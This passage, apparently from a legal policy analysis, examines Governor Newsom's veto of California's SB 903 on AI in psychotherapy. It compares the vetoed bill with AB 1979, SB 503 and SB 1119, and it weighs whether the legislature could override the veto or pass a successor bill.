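It is less certain that the approval had to be "direct." Since the bill did not define "review and approval," a clinic could have argued that a psychiatrist had approved a fixed table matching scores to services, and that the AI only applied it. The FDA exception suggests that one general approval is not enough, but it did not cover triage, so the argument is stronger for triage than for therapy chatbots. Still, a cautious clinic would probably have had someone check every result, causing the delay Newsom objected to.

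The concern about general-purpose AI is partly right, because the bill did not specify whether the company's purpose or the user's determined what counted as a psychotherapy service. If the user's purpose counted, the bill would have covered a general assistant whenever someone with depression asked it for a treatment plan. None of the bill's exemptions mentioned general-purpose AI.

A short amendment could have fixed the problem by specifying that only the provider's purpose counted. The bill would still have covered a therapist who used a general assistant to draft a patient's diagnosis, as it was clearly meant to.

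The objection that the bill was too broad is the hardest to test, because the bill's provisions differed so much in reach. The rule on detecting emotions was so broad that it was unclear whether a supervised chatbot could respond sympathetically to a sad message. A cleared chatbot could have talked with patients without approval, but it might not have been allowed to adapt to their moods. By contrast, therapists would not have needed a patient's consent to use AI for billing, and the ban on misusing therapy data mostly repeated existing law.

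A California governor can reduce or remove individual items of spending in a bill, but must accept or reject the rest as a whole. Newsom's veto is therefore weak evidence of what he thought of the advertising ban or the consent rule.

When SB 903 passed, Padilla's office said the bill "draws a clear line" between AI as a professional's tool and AI as the professional. Newsom's invitation to keep working suggests he accepted much of this aim. Bihorac similarly interprets the governor's decisions to mean that he agrees professional judgment matters but disagrees about how to protect it.

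Clark Harvey had urged Newsom to sign the bill. Organized labor responded mostly favorably to that day's decisions, according to *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026). Unions had pressed for nine AI bills. Newsom signed seven and vetoed two that would have protected health care workers. Lorena Gonzalez, president of the California Labor Federation, welcomed the new laws but said there was still work to do, "especially to regulate AI in healthcare and demand human oversight." She was responding to the unions' whole package, not to the veto of SB 903 in particular.

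### AB 1979

On the day of the veto, Newsom signed AB 1979, which covers AI in health care generally. Nonalgorithmic describes three provisions:

- Health facilities that use clinical decision support must take reasonable steps to protect the independent judgment of licensed clinicians.
- AI may not independently perform functions reserved to a licensee.
- Health care chatbots come under California's medical confidentiality law.

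Clinical decision support software helps clinicians decide what to do, for example by suggesting a diagnosis or warning that a patient is at risk. The Governor of California's September 30 press release, *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026), describes the new protection for clinicians' judgment as applying to "AI or other clinical decision tools." The protection may therefore also cover simpler software, such as a questionnaire with a fixed table of recommendations, whereas SB 903 covered only AI.

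AB 1979 is probably not in force yet. California laws signed in September normally take effect on the following January 1, so it should apply from January 1, 2027 unless its text sets another date.

Newsom also signed SB 503, which requires developers and deployers of these tools to identify, document and mitigate specified risks of biased impact, and requires deployers to keep monitoring for them. SB 903 had no equivalent requirements.

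### AB 1979 and SB 903 compared

| Subject | SB 903 (vetoed) | AB 1979 (signed) |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical work by AI | Five kinds of act needed a licensed professional's review and approval | AI may not independently perform functions reserved to a licensee |
| Clinicians' own judgment | Professionals had to use AI in a clinically appropriate way | Health facilities must take reasonable steps to preserve it |
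| Triage and screening | Needed approval, apart from giving and scoring standard questionnaires | Covered only where the task is reserved to a licensee |
| Confidentiality | AI used in psychotherapy records had to comply with medical confidentiality law | Health care chatbots come under that law |
| Recording and transcription by AI | Needed the patient's informed and documented consent | Not among the three provisions |
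| Advertising companion chatbots as therapy | Banned | Not among the three provisions |
| Employees who must use a faulty tool | Protected from discipline under the bill | Not among the three provisions |

The two measures are most similar on clinical work, but they set different tests. Suppose a clinic's AI reads new patients' answers and assigns each patient to a treatment program, and a nurse glances through the day's assignments each evening. Under SB 903, a licensed professional would have had to review and approve each assignment, and a board could have argued that a glance was not a review. Under AB 1979, the clinic could reply that the AI does not act independently, because a nurse is in charge of it.

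In July, Padilla removed the similar word "independent" from SB 903's rule on therapeutic decisions. If AB 1979's text matches Nonalgorithmic's description, a company could argue that distant supervision satisfies the new law.

Some of the acts SB 903 listed may also fall outside AB 1979 because they don't require a license. For example, labeling a patient's voice "hopeless" probably doesn't require one, since anyone may say that a person sounds hopeless, but using that label to diagnose depression clearly would.

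How AB 1979 affects chatbots sold directly to the public depends on who its ban on independent AI covers. If the ban reaches companies outside the health care system, a chatbot that treats depression with no clinician involved would be performing a licensed function. AB 1979 would then resemble SB 903's central rule from April, which Padilla dropped in June. But a regulator would still have to prove that the conversations amounted to psychotherapy, as it must under the older licensing laws. If the ban covers only health care providers, it changes nothing for companies outside the health care system.

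It is also unclear whether AB 1979's duty to preserve clinicians' judgment covers therapists in private practice. In much of California law, a "health facility" is a place that admits patients for at least 24 hours, such as a hospital. AB 3030, the 2024 law on AI messages to patients, lists clinics and physicians' offices separately for this reason. If AB 1979 uses the term in the same way, the duty would not cover most outpatient therapy. SB 903 would have covered both hospitals and psychologists working alone.

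AB 1979 may protect confidentiality more strongly than SB 903. SB 903 left unclear whether it extended the Confidentiality of Medical Information Act to more software companies, but AB 1979 names health care chatbots. An app that offers to treat anxiety seems to be one, while a companion chatbot that users happen to confide in is a harder case. An AI note-taker is not a chatbot, so this provision probably does not cover the company that stores its transcripts.

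### What remains uncovered

The clearest gap is in advertising. A company that sells an "AI therapist" and openly says the product is unlicensed software probably does not violate AB 489, the 2025 law on professional titles. To win a case for unlicensed practice or advertising, a board would have to show more than the product's name.

Patients also have no new right to be told that AI is transcribing a therapy session. California's general privacy law already makes it illegal to record a confidential conversation, including a therapy session, without everyone's consent. But it does not require a therapist to explain what the AI tool is for or to document whether the patient consented, and it less clearly applies to software that transcribes speech without saving any audio.

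A therapist may also give a client an uncleared chatbot to use between sessions without approving what it says. The therapist must still meet the standard of care, and AB 1979 may apply if the chatbot treats the client on its own. Neither rule specifies how often the therapist should read the transcripts. SB 903 did not either, but it would have given the licensing boards a reason to write regulations on it.

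On September 30, Newsom vetoed two bills that would have protected clinicians who disagree with their employers' software. SB 903 would have shielded them from discipline for some faults in tools they had to use. AB 2575 would have protected clinicians who override a tool's recommendation and limited a legal defense that blames a clinician for failing to override AI. According to Nonalgorithmic's summary of his AB 2575 veto message, Newsom objected that the Labor Commissioner would have had to decide questions about clinical standards beyond that office's expertise. He did not discuss the provision on the legal defense in the message.

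AB 1979 requires a hospital to take reasonable steps to preserve a psychologist's judgment. That should at least mean letting the psychologist reject a software recommendation to discharge a patient whom the psychologist considers suicidal. It is less clear what happens if the psychologist rejects many recommendations and the hospital then gives them a poor performance review. Bihorac asks more generally what a clinician needs to resist a system that the institution has bought and encouraged everyone to use.

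### SB 1119 and younger users

Minors gained more protection than adults. On September 10, Newsom signed SB 1119, which adds safeguards for minors who use companion chatbots and requires operators to undergo independent child safety audits. According to WilmerHale, a child who suffers actual harm from a violation can sue, or a parent or guardian can sue on the child's behalf.

SB 903 offered no express right to sue, so a teenager harmed by a companion chatbot may have a better remedy under SB 1119 than SB 903 would have provided. But the new law protects users because of their age, whether or not the chatbot offers therapy. It does not protect a 30-year-old with depression who relies on the same product, though SB 243, the 2025 law on companion chatbots, still requires a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts.

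### Override and a possible successor

Lawmakers can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each house, or 54 votes in the Assembly and 27 in the Senate. SB 903 had passed both houses with far more votes than that. The California State Senate's *Governor's Vetoes* (2025), the previous year's official list, shows the 27-vote Senate figure beside a vetoed bill.

The legislature has nevertheless not overridden a veto since 1979 (CalMatters, 2024). Legislators may be much less willing to defy a governor, especially one from their own party, than to vote for a popular bill. LegiScan still lists the veto as awaiting consideration, but the chance to override it ended with the two-year session on November 30, 2026.

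A new attempt would therefore need a new bill, which lawmakers could introduce in the 2027–28 session once it opens on December 7, 2026. CalMatters noted that lawmakers usually try again after a veto, often working with the governor's office on the concerns in the veto message. A lighter rule for low-risk screening results and a definition that clearly excludes general assistants might address the concerns about SB 903.

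But Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so a different governor would decide whether to sign the new bill. The incoming governor might share Newsom's concerns about screening or might have signed SB 903 as it stood. A sponsor who narrowed the bill to satisfy Newsom's message could give up provisions the new governor would have accepted.
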